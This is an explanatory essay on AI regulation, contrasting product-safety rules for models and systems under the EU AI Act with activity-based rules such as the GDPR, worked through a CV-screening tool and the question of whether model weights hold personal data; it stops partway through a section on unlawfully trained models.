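# Regulating AI models as products or regulating what is done with them

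## What is the difference between regulating a model and regulating what is done with it?

A government can regulate an AI model, the trained software inside products such as ChatGPT, much as it regulates a kettle, by requiring the maker to check it before sale and letting an authority order it off the market. It can also regulate how people use AI, so that anyone who uses it to screen job applicants or profile customers has to follow certain rules and show that they do. Lawmakers have tried both, often in the same statute. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2026, sorts AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In the United States, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl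 and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). The press calls them all AI legislation, whether they concern deepfakes, biased decisions or rogue systems.

### Models, weights and systems

The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which are very long sequences of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer hides words in enormous amounts of text, has the network predict them, and adjusts the weights after each round to make later predictions slightly better. The developer ends up with a file of weights and a specification of the calculations that use them, called the architecture. Anyone with both and enough computing hardware can run the model.

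A bare language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It is not yet a product, because it has no screen, no record of yesterday's conversation and no way to send an email. Engineers turn it into an AI system by adding an interface, standing instructions that the user normally never sees (the system prompt), filters on requests and answers, connections to databases or the web, and logs that let staff watch for misuse. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act makes the same distinction, treating models as essential components that become systems only with additions such as a user interface. The European Commission advises that an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, will typically count as a system too, because it usually has some kind of interface.

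The distinction hardly mattered for older AI, because each model was usually built for one use. A bank that wanted to score loan applications trained a model on past loans whose outcomes it knew, and usually trained a new one to score something else. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast such models with general-purpose models, which learn no particular task beyond filling gaps in their training data and which other companies can adapt without knowing how the developer built them.

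Suppose three firms use the same model weights. The first builds a chatbot by adding a text window and a system prompt. The second builds a hiring tool by writing a program that gives the model a job advertisement and a stack of CVs and asks for a ranking. The third builds a hacking tool by removing the filters, giving the model a command line and a network connection, and feeding the result of each command back in until an attack succeeds. Something close to this is already on the market. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected cyberdefenders, with the same underlying model but different safeguards.

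The weights alone also don't determine how capable the resulting system is. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress that the surrounding software and the computing power available during use now contribute a good deal. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, did better on many tasks when it had longer to work on them.

### Two legal traditions

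Product law developed around objects like kettles. Before a manufacturer may sell a kettle in the European Union, it has to check the design against safety requirements, keep the paperwork that proves it, and put the CE mark on the product. If the kettles start to melt, a national authority can order the company to stop selling them or to recall them. Nearly all of these rules concern the kettle and the firms that make and sell it, not what the buyer boils in it. Rules of this type make up a product-based regime.

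A haulage firm's lorries must pass a technical approval, as any product might, but the law also governs how they are driven. EU rules generally limit a driver to nine hours at the wheel in a day, and inspectors can check this using a recording device in the cab. Data protection law is concerned almost entirely with activities rather than objects. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company that keeps customers' addresses must collect them for a stated purpose, hold no more than that purpose needs, keep them accurate and secure, delete them in time, and be able to prove all this to a regulator. These duties are largely the same whether the addresses are in a spreadsheet or a card index. An activity-based regime like this applies to whoever carries out the activity, whatever tools they use.

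Both kinds of rule apply to a lorry without conflict. Engineers certify its brakes and inspectors check its driver's hours, and neither has to plan for the lorry becoming a different kind of machine in use.

### Four things a rule can attach to

Lawmakers can apply AI rules to the model, the system, the activity or the company. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated models by making developers write safety plans for those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with a minimum training cost of $100 million added late in the process. The AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems cover software for use in employment, such as a tool that sorts job applicants. That software will have to meet them from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the EU first planned, the National Law Review reported. An Illinois law regulates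 the activity by prohibiting discriminatory uses of AI in hiring, and it binds the employer whichever software the employer bought. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour applying rules to the company, for instance to any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year.

In practice, laws combine rules on AI systems with rules on their use, sometimes in a single prohibition. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and the ban has been in force since 2 December. According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, it covers both supplying such a system and using one.

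What triggers a duty is also distinct from what the duty requires. The trigger in SB 1047 was a property of the model, the amount of computation used to train it, but the duties fell on the developer, who had to write the plan and take reasonable care. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists other possible triggers, including the cost of developing a model, its score on tests such as finding software vulnerabilities, and the number of its commercial users. Some of the dispute over "model-based" regulation is about which trigger to use. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, leave the wider merits of SB 1047 aside and object to its use of training computation as the trigger.

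### Why AI fits neither tradition neatly

A model is a thing in the sense that matters to product law, because a developer makes it, can sell it, and can have it stolen. An assessor can check whether a kettle boils water, but the uses of a general-purpose model have no such job in common, as Wang and colleagues point out. A hiring tool raises questions of discrimination, a generator of children's stories raises questions of suitability and authors' rights, and a coding assistant may leave security holes. These uses share only technical features, chiefly the size of the model and the computation that went into it. Rules for the model therefore tend to rely on those features and be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Curl and Rozenshtein compare AI to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what somebody builds around it.

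Testing has the same problem. An evaluator can compare a loan scorer's predictions with what borrowers repaid, and a second evaluator can repeat the comparison. For a general-purpose model, there is no single right answer to compare with, so evaluators use sets of questions as proxies for broad abilities, and the scores are often only weakly related to performance in a real office or hospital.

Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should mostly aim at uses and their consequences. They allow an exception when three conditions hold: rules on use cannot work in practice, the danger is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology itself, and the benefits of a technical rule outweigh its harms. This exception could be very wide for the most advanced models. Mass-casualty weapons and large cyberattacks are the dangers that prompted bills like SB 1047, and they are also the ones where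 remedies after the event help least.

Laws that regulate what is done with AI can hold an employer responsible for ranking applicants with someone else's model, but the employer often cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. The developer could do both, and developers of large models should be easy to find because there are few of them. But a developer cannot foresee most of the ways customers will use a general tool, and legal liability usually requires that the harm was foreseeable. Wang and colleagues note that telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people organise by phone.

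Changes after sale cause trouble for both traditions. A kettle doesn't change after it is sold, but a developer that serves a model over the internet can replace the weights, rewrite the system prompt or tighten a filter overnight for every customer at once. Customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. Under the component parts doctrine in American product liability law, the supplier of a component is generally liable for harm only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. The doctrine depends on courts being able to tell the component from the finished product. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning undermines this distinction because it alters the component itself, and that courts will need long and expensive inquiries into who changed what.

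Unlike a kettle, which takes steel and a factory to make, a model can be copied at almost no cost to anywhere with enough disk space. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act lists several ways to put a model on the market, including remote access through a programming interface and direct download. A remote customer never holds the weights, and the developer can cut off access at any time. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep a working copy indefinitely and pass it on.

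### Where the model ends

If some duties apply to the model and others to the system, someone has to define where the model ends and the system begins. The question is pressing under the EU AI Act, which puts many of its duties on the "provider". Article 3 defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. One company can therefore be the provider of a model and another the provider of the system built on it.

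Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, examined how regulators and researchers distinguish AI models from AI systems. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 definitions of models, many of which described a model only by its place in a system. Most of the official wording comes from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose 2019 AI principles influenced international standards, American federal guidance and the AI Act.

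The OECD's use of the word "model" has changed. In 2019 its experts treated a model as a representation of the system's surroundings, like the picture of the road that a self-driving car relies on. By 2024 a single OECD memorandum used the word in five senses, including a component of the system, a function from inputs to outputs, and the part that chooses the action. The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition of a system, but the EU then adopted much of this vocabulary in a law that uses it to allocate duties.

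Sun and colleagues define a model narrowly. For today's neural networks, it is the "trained parameters and their architecture", and everything else belongs to the system. The system prompt is therefore not part of the model, and neither is a store of documents that a chatbot searches before it answers. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that someone trains and attaches to the original, is part of the model because it has no use on its own. Filters are harder to classify. Some are plain word lists, but others are neural networks with trained weights, and Sun and colleagues treat these as possibly part of a model in one passage and as system components in another. Companies also use the terms inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4, while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters in the product. Sun and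 colleagues argue that a firm whose product contains its own model should have a model provider's duties, regardless of how it labels or packages the two.

On their account, an unclear boundary produces three failures: duties fall on the wrong party, two parties do the same compliance work, or a duty is left between them and nobody performs it. The reasoning is sound, but it rests on how supply chains work and on a few cases, with no count of how often the failures happen.

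Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, but the restriction applied to the service and left a complaint about the model's weights unresolved. The authority had acted partly because it found no adequate legal basis for OpenAI's use of personal data in training. OpenAI added disclosures and user controls, and the service returned within a month, but the company did not say publicly whether it had removed the disputed data from the model or isolated it inside.

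A Chinese case is weaker support. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's model and argued that the explicit talk came from that model. The court examined how they had modified the system prompt and configured the safety constraints, and held them responsible. Sun and colleagues' definitions lead to the same verdict, so the court handled the boundary well enough without them. Their last example is the facial recognition company Clearview AI. An American settlement restricted access to its database of faceprints and left the matching algorithm alone, while authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia objected to the faceprints themselves as biometric data. Sun and colleagues attribute that difference mainly to privacy law.

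### Four tests for a duty

A fair comparison of the two approaches needs tests that favour neither from the start. One test is whether a duty applies before harm occurs. Curl and Rozenshtein regard prevention as most valuable where harm is fast or irreversible, as with an attack on critical infrastructure. But prevention requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and they may forbid too much. Rules that respond after harm occurs let lawmakers learn from events, but people get hurt first.

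A duty must also fall on someone able to act on it. Tort lawyers call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider, and people can reasonably disagree about who that is with AI. If a chatbot gives false medical advice, the developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the company offering it could have added warnings, and the patient could have asked a doctor. Rules for companies far up the supply chain are less precise because a chip maker or a developer cannot see how people will use the technology, while those who can see how it is used may be unable to change it.

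Another test is whether a duty still works after the model is copied or modified. A duty may work well on the original developer but fail once a thousand other people have the weights, or once one of them has fine-tuned the model. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that light fine-tuning, which takes little computation, can get around a model's safety guardrails.

The remaining test is enforcement. Someone has to be able to observe whether a company complies, and an agency needs the legal power, staff and money to pursue those that do not. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. Deterrence research cited by Curl and Rozenshtein suggests that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, so a regulator that can see what happens inside a laboratory may achieve more than one that can impose enormous fines. Foreign and anonymous users are hard to punish.

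A duty can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. Compulsory testing before release takes effect early, falls on companies that can carry it out, and is fairly easy to check. But it covers only the weights as tested, so anyone who later downloads and retrains them has a model that nobody has assessed.

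## How does product-safety law work when the product is an AI system?

EU lawmakers took the AI Act's main procedure from the law on toys, lifts and medical devices. Since 2008 the EU has regulated such products under one general method, the New Legislative Framework.

Lawmakers first set out in general terms what a product has to achieve, in what are called essential requirements. One of those for toys is that small children must not be able to swallow or inhale the parts. Private standards organisations then write technical standards that give engineers a more exact test. Under the toy standard, a part is too small if it fits into a test cylinder about three centimetres wide. Manufacturers can prove safety in some other way. But if the European Commission has accepted the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a toy that meets it enjoys a presumption of conformity,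 meaning that authorities treat it as lawful unless they can show otherwise.

The manufacturer then carries out a conformity assessment, which means checking the product against the requirements and filing the evidence. Often it can do this alone, but for riskier products, or where no standard covers the design, it must hire a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a government. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and may sell the product in all 27 member states. No public authority has examined the product by then. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) contrasts this with medicines, which a public agency must approve before sale. The EU reasons that the manufacturer knows the design best. Once the product is on sale, market surveillance authorities can order the company to repair, withdraw or recall it.

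### Which AI systems count as high-risk

The AI Act uses this method only for high-risk systems. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, and leaves most other systems alone apart from some disclosure duties.

Article 6 makes a system high-risk in either of two cases. The first is when the system is a product covered by one of the existing safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside assessment. Some software that interprets medical scans is a typical example. The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The Commission can add uses without a full legislative procedure, but only within those eight areas.

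The 2026 amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, narrowed the Annex I case by requiring a safety component to have the purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would count, but software that only shortens the wait would not. The Commission can also set aside particular AI Act requirements where the older safety law protects people equally well.

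Whether an AI system is high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act depends on its intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The same model weights can therefore be used in a high-risk hiring tool and in a recipe generator whose provider has hardly any duties under the Act.

Providers state the purpose of their own systems, so they might try to word it in a way that avoids the law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to prevent that. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Ruling out recruitment in the terms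 of service would not help a provider whose advertisements show recruiters using the product. Similarly, under toy law, a manufacturer can't avoid the small-parts rule by printing "not for under-threes" on a baby's rattle.

On this reading, many all-purpose chatbots could be high-risk, because their sellers advertise them for every kind of office work. However, the Commission issued the text as a draft for consultation, and no final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Agents fit the definition even less well, because their users give them new tasks every day.

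### A CV-screening tool, from purpose to CE mark

Suppose a small software firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants by passing their CVs and the job advertisement to another company's general-purpose model. The firm declares that the tool is for shortlisting candidates for office jobs from CVs in English or German. Annex III covers the filtering of job applications, so the tool is high-risk. The firm is the provider because it sells the tool under its own name. The model's developer has separate duties concerning the model.

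Article 6(3) exempts systems from the high-risk category if they play a minor part in a human decision, for instance by performing a narrow procedural task or doing preparatory work for a person's assessment. In the Act as passed in 2024, the provider decides whether its system qualifies, documents its reasons and registers the system, and no authority reviews the decision before sale. Kaminski and Selbst see a potential loophole in this, and an incentive to add a human reviewer for show. A program that copied names and addresses from CVs into a form might qualify. The ranking tool can't, because the exemption excludes any system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their likely performance at work is profiling.

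So the firm has to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It must run a risk management system to identify what could go wrong and reduce each risk to an acceptable level. For example, the model might mark down people with career gaps, which would hurt mothers in particular. The firm must also use data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. It can do that for its own test CVs, but it has never seen most of the text the developer trained the model on.

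Other articles require technical documentation, automatic logs, a design that lets a recruiter overrule the ranking, and instructions for employers that include how well the tool performs for different groups of people. Article 15 also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the meaning of accuracy here is not obvious. If the firm measures it by how often the tool agrees with recruiters' past choices, a tool that repeats their prejudices will score well.

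Article 43 lets the firm carry out the conformity assessment itself. According to Kaminski and Selbst, the firm has to verify that its quality management system meets the Act's thirteen-point list, that its documents show compliance with the requirements, and that it has a system for monitoring the tool after sale. The same applies to nearly all Annex III systems, including those that run critical infrastructure. Providers of biometric systems, however, need an outside assessor unless they follow published standards. AI in an Annex I product goes through whatever outside assessment the older safety law requires.

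The firm then signs its declaration of conformity, enters the tool in an EU database and adds the CE mark. It has to keep the paperwork for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

The firm must keep collecting data on how the tool performs for its customers under Article 72. Article 73, as passed in 2024, gives providers no more than 15 days to report most serious incidents. Breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so the firm would have to report unlawful discrimination much as a lift company reports an injury. If the tool stops complying, the firm must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and an authority can order this if the firm doesn't act. Breaking the provider's duties can cost €15 million or 3% of annual revenue.

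Faults in AI systems can be hard to detect. A user notices when a kettle melts, but an applicant turned down by a biased system can't tell that from the rejection email. The bias shows only when somebody compares thousands of applications.

### When the tool changes

The AI Act requires the provider to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification to the software. This is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

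The firm would not have to reassess the system after redesigning a menu, but it would after adding a feature that predicts which employees are about to resign, because it assessed a tool for shortlisting applicants. The hard case, which is also likely to be the most common, arises when the developer retires the old model and the firm moves to its successor. The purpose and the interface stay the same, but the new model may rank thousands of people differently, and its errors may affect different groups. The firm can't know whether the change has hurt compliance until it repeats its tests, so it has to do much of the reassessment to find out whether one is required.

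A change doesn't trigger a new assessment if the firm foresaw it and documented it in the first one. The firm could commit to running every new model on the same test CVs and releasing it only if the results stay within set limits. It is unclear whether an authority would accept "we will switch to whatever model comes next" as a planned change. The problem is even bigger if the developer replaces the weights behind the same programming interface without telling the firm.

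Under Article 25, another company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that buys a general chatbot and sets it to rank CVs might therefore have to produce the whole file. But if the seller had advertised the chatbot for all office work, including hiring, the Commission's draft reading is that it was already high-risk and the seller was already its provider. An employer could have trouble telling which case applies. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

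### What the employer has to do

The AI Act is a product law, but it also regulates what is done with high-risk systems by placing duties on deployers, the organisations that use them. An employer that buys the CV tool must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, check that the data it enters are suitable, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must tell its workers' representatives before using the tool in the workplace and tell applicants that the tool plays a part in decisions about them. If the tool causes a serious incident, the employer must report it and stop using the tool. Applicants can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

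Some deployers also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using an AI system. This group is narrow (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), consisting mainly of public bodies and private companies that provide public services, along with certain lenders and insurers. A town council that buys the CV tool would have to do the assessment, but a supermarket chain would not, even if it rejects far more applicants with the tool.

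The employer's duties depend heavily on the provider's. Kaminski and Selbst note that the provider decides how much human oversight the tool needs, and the employer mostly just has to follow the manual. An employer can follow a poor manual faithfully and still treat applicants unfairly. The 2026 amendment recognizes that bias can come from deployers as well as providers. It allows both to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this.

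### Postponed dates and late standards

The firm doesn't have to do any of this yet. The rules for hiring software and all other Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in Annex I products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market when their rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A firm that sells its CV tool before the start date and changes little could avoid the procedure for years.

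In the preamble to the amendment, lawmakers blame late standards and the slow creation of national authorities for the extra burden on companies. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. According to a presentation among the papers of the Council of the EU, the deadline slipped from April 2025 to August 2026, with delivery projected for the second half of that year. In October 2025 the two organisations decided to skip the formal vote on drafts that do well in consultation, as *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. Consultation comments on those drafts will have to wait for the next version.

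The first standard, on quality management systems, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard has legal effect only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the Official Journal. The Commission published the reference for this one in October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on Ingenieros.es, a Spanish engineering portal. The CV firm can therefore use the standard to set up its procedures and staff responsibilities, but the standard doesn't specify how much bias is too much.

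### Can a product law protect rights?

Almost everyone accepts that a toy can carry some risk and still be safe enough, but there is no similar agreement about how much discrimination is acceptable. The best-known academic criticism of the AI Act starts from this difference. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) describe the Act as a hybrid of two traditions of EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights, and warn that it can fail if it ignores how differently the two are designed. In another version of the article, they say the mixture may deliver too little of both.

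Suppose the firm finds that its CV tool shortlists equally qualified women slightly less often than men. Under Article 9, the firm must reduce this risk as far as it reasonably can, and may then accept the remaining risk if it considers that risk acceptable. A court hearing a discrimination case would instead ask whether the employer had wronged a particular applicant. Kaminski and Selbst argue that recalls also imply that some harm is tolerable, because they come after some harm has happened. In an earlier article, Kaminski argued that risk regulation tends to assume that a technology must be fixed so that people can use it. Lawmakers who assume this are less likely to conclude that nobody should rank job applicants by machine.

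The critics also object to who makes the decisions. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, observe that the EU had never before used CE marks and harmonised standards to certify respect for fundamental rights. Kaminski and Selbst call it "downright bizarre" to leave such choices to private standards organisations. The EU keeps some control, since the Commission can reject a standard that neglects rights and write its own specifications, and the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. But the public still sees little of the drafting, and in November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission about this (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

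Enforcement may also be poorly suited to protecting rights. Finland planned to coordinate it through its transport and communications agency and Italy through its cybersecurity agency, though Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities. An applicant who suspects discrimination can complain to the authority, but the AI Act gives them no right to sue the provider. The GDPR gives people a right to sue, and their cases have let the Court of Justice develop the law.

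AI in an Annex I product counts as high-risk only if the older law already required an outside assessor. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure may assess their own systems, even though critical infrastructure is plainly a safety matter. The contrast critics often draw between outside assessment for safety and self-assessment for rights is therefore real but a little misleading.

The best reply is that product duties apply before the harm occurs and fall on the party that can redesign the system. Under discrimination law, a rejected applicant has to suspect something, find evidence and bring a case against one employer, who probably can't repair the software. The AI Act makes the provider look for bias before the first sale, and one correction reaches every employer that uses the tool. The applicant loses nothing, because equality law and the GDPR still apply. The product rules may also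 help her, because Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights demand the provider's documentation, which she would struggle to get on her own.

This answers the charge that the Act replaces rights with safety engineering. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about who decides what is acceptable, since a firm that assesses itself against a vague requirement has an incentive to be lenient. It is also weaker for tools built on general-purpose models. The CV firm can rewrite its prompt, remove names from the CVs or buy a different model, but it may be unable to correct a bias in the weights. The model's developer could retrain it, but has none of the high-risk duties for a hiring tool that another company designed and sold.

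## How does a regime of processing principles and accountability work on AI?

A hiring tool that ranks CVs processes personal data, so it falls under both the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR took effect in 2018 and never mentions artificial intelligence. It governs the "processing" of personal data, which covers almost anything a company can do with information about an identifiable living person, from collecting it to deleting it. Every company behind the tool therefore has to ask what it does with such data, including the developer of the underlying model, which has no high-risk duties for the tool under the AI Act.

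### Who has to comply, and with what

Most of the duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process the data. An employer that uses the tool to choose whom to interview is a controller. The software firm that runs the tool is a processor if it handles the CVs only on the employer's instructions. A processor has fewer duties, mainly to follow those instructions, keep the data secure and help the employer comply. If the firm keeps the CVs to improve its own product, it becomes a controller too, because it is using them for its own purpose. These roles depend on what each company does, regardless of the contract.

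Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company that holds its customers' addresses, for example, to state its purpose for processing them and delete them once they are no longer needed for it. The company may not reuse the data in ways that are incompatible with that purpose. Processing must also be fair and transparent, and it must have one of six legal bases, such as the person's consent, a contract with them or the company's "legitimate interest".

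Under the AI Act, the purpose a provider declares determines which duties apply to the product, whereas under the GDPR, the purpose a controller declares limits what it may later do with the data. For example, a shop that collects addresses to deliver parcels can't later sell those addresses.

Article 5 ends with accountability, the duty to comply with its principles and to be able to prove it. If the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the controller must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. The assessment describes the planned processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures against them. An employer that ranks applicants by machine would almost certainly have to do one. The employer has to show the result to the authority before starting only if a high risk remains despite the measures.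 As with the CV tool's self-assessment under the AI Act, usually nobody outside the company checks the impact assessment in advance.

When authorities investigate, they can demand documents, order a company to change its processing, and limit or ban that processing temporarily or permanently. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

A company that only sells software for customers to run on their own computers processes nobody's data, so it is neither controller nor processor. The GDPR's preamble encourages such producers to design with data protection in mind, but Article 25 makes this a binding duty only for controllers. A developer is accountable for the personal data it used to train a model, but it has no duties under the GDPR merely for having made the model.

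### From scraped text to a rejected applicant

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national data protection authorities sit, addressed AI models in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* distinguishes developing a model from deploying it and advises authorities to examine the stages within each. For a chatbot or hiring tool, it helps to separate four activities: collecting data, training the model, offering the service and using it.

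A developer that copies text from the public web is a controller for all the personal data in it, even if it has no interest in the people concerned. It normally has to inform them. The GDPR makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, but the Board wants the conditions for that exception fully met.

Sensitive data are a harder problem. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data on health, religion, political opinions and similar matters unless an exception applies. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice ruled that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Any copy of a large part of the web will include sensitive data, such as details of someone's illness. The EDPB cited the Meta ruling but left the problem outside the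 scope of its opinion.

During training, the developer has to show that it needs the personal data and what it needs them for. Just saying that the data are for "AI" would probably not be enough. Authorities should expect the developer to explain what type of model it is, what it should be able to do, and whether it will be sold or kept for internal use. This is easy for a loan-scoring model, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list its uses, even though it can describe the model.

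Once the service is running, the company that offers the chatbot is normally the controller for its users' accounts and conversations. It has to keep this data secure and deal with people who find that the chatbot gives out false information about them, including people who have never used it.

The customer's use is a fourth activity with its own controller. The employer needs a legal basis for ranking applicants and has to tell them about it. Under Article 22, it generally may not leave a decision with serious effects on someone entirely to a machine. Having a recruiter sign the rejection doesn't necessarily satisfy this rule. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score is itself such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, and the same reasoning could apply to a firm that scores job applicants. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about a friend's divorce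 has no duties under the GDPR, which exempts purely personal activities.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

These activities plainly involve personal data, but it is less clear whether the finished weights contain any. If they do, storing the model is processing, any company that downloads it needs a legal basis, and people might be able to demand that the developer remove their data from it. If they don't, the GDPR covers only the training data, what users type in and what the model produces.

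The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, a German regional authority, took the second view in its July 2024 discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. The paper starts from how a language model handles text. Software cuts the text into fragments called tokens, so that the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's weights to capture how likely each fragment is to follow others in a given context. The weights record that "ller" often comes after "Mü", but, according to the Hamburg authority, they hold no entry about Mia Müller. The authority contrasts this with an IP address or a library card number, which exists to point to one person or device. The Danish authority had similarly compared a model to a statistical report.

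Researchers have nevertheless made language models reproduce passages from their training data, sometimes with personal details. The Hamburg authority responds by citing a Court of Justice rule that data count as personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. It argues that extraction attacks take expertise and time and may be illegal under German law.

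The argument from tokens would also apply to a text file. Its individual characters carry no information about anyone, but the file still contains Mia Müller's address if somebody can read it back out. The argument from effort is better, but it depends on how good the attacks are at the time. The Hamburg paper mentions a research team that spent about $200 on 25 million queries, and objects that this figure leaves out the team's expertise and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. But the researchers needed that comparison to prove that the model had memorised its training data, whereas a stalker can check a phone number by calling it. The authority also advises companies that run a model to add filters against extraction, which suggests that it doesn't consider the risk negligible.

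The EDPB came to a different conclusion five months later, in reply to questions from the Irish authority. It found that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in a mathematical form that hides the connection. It therefore called for a case-by-case assessment. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can download has to withstand more means of extraction than one that only a company's employees can access. Some models fail this test by design, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

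The developer has to supply the evidence that its model is anonymous. The Board suggests looking at how the developer chose its sources, what it filtered out, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence the result. The developer should also have tested the model by attacking it, although passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tried. If the documents don't support the claim of anonymity, the authority can find a breach of the accountability principle without extracting any names itself. Accountability matters most here because a regulator could hardly search billions of weights for personal data.

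The EDPB's opinion doesn't bind the courts, and the Court of Justice had not ruled on the question when the Hamburg authority wrote its discussion paper. But the opinion is addressed to all the national authorities, who should take the "utmost account" of it, so it carries more weight than a paper from one of them.

### The legitimate-interest test

A developer can't ask everyone who wrote something online for consent, so it will usually rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB accepts that this can work for AI if the developer passes the usual three-step test.

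First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users qualifies. Second, the processing must be necessary. A developer may not use personal data if a model that involves none would achieve its aim just as effectively, and the amount of any personal data it does use must be proportionate.

The last step, which weighs the developer's interest against those of the people concerned, is the hardest. The result depends largely on whether those people could reasonably expect their data to be used to train a model. Someone who posts on an open forum may expect more reuse than someone who writes to a small group, and a sentence in a privacy policy isn't enough to settle what they could expect. If their interests outweigh the developer's, the developer can change the result by taking measures beyond its existing legal duties, such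 as replacing names and email addresses in the training data with invented ones, waiting between collection and training so that people have time to object, or leaving out websites whose owners ask not to be scraped.

The Board did not apply the test to any actual company. Its opinion sets out what a regulator should ask, but two careful regulators could still weigh the same facts differently. A developer can't be sure it has passed until an authority or court agrees, which may be years after it trained the model.

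### Using a model that someone trained unlawfully

If the developer fails the test, the authority can fine it, restrict the processing or order it to erase data and, in some cases, the model. But by then other companies may have built products on the model. The EDPB distinguishes three scenarios for later use.

If the model still contains personal data and the original developer keeps using it, the authority has to decide case by case how far the initial breach affects the later processing. If it relies on legitimate interest again, that breach counts against the developer.

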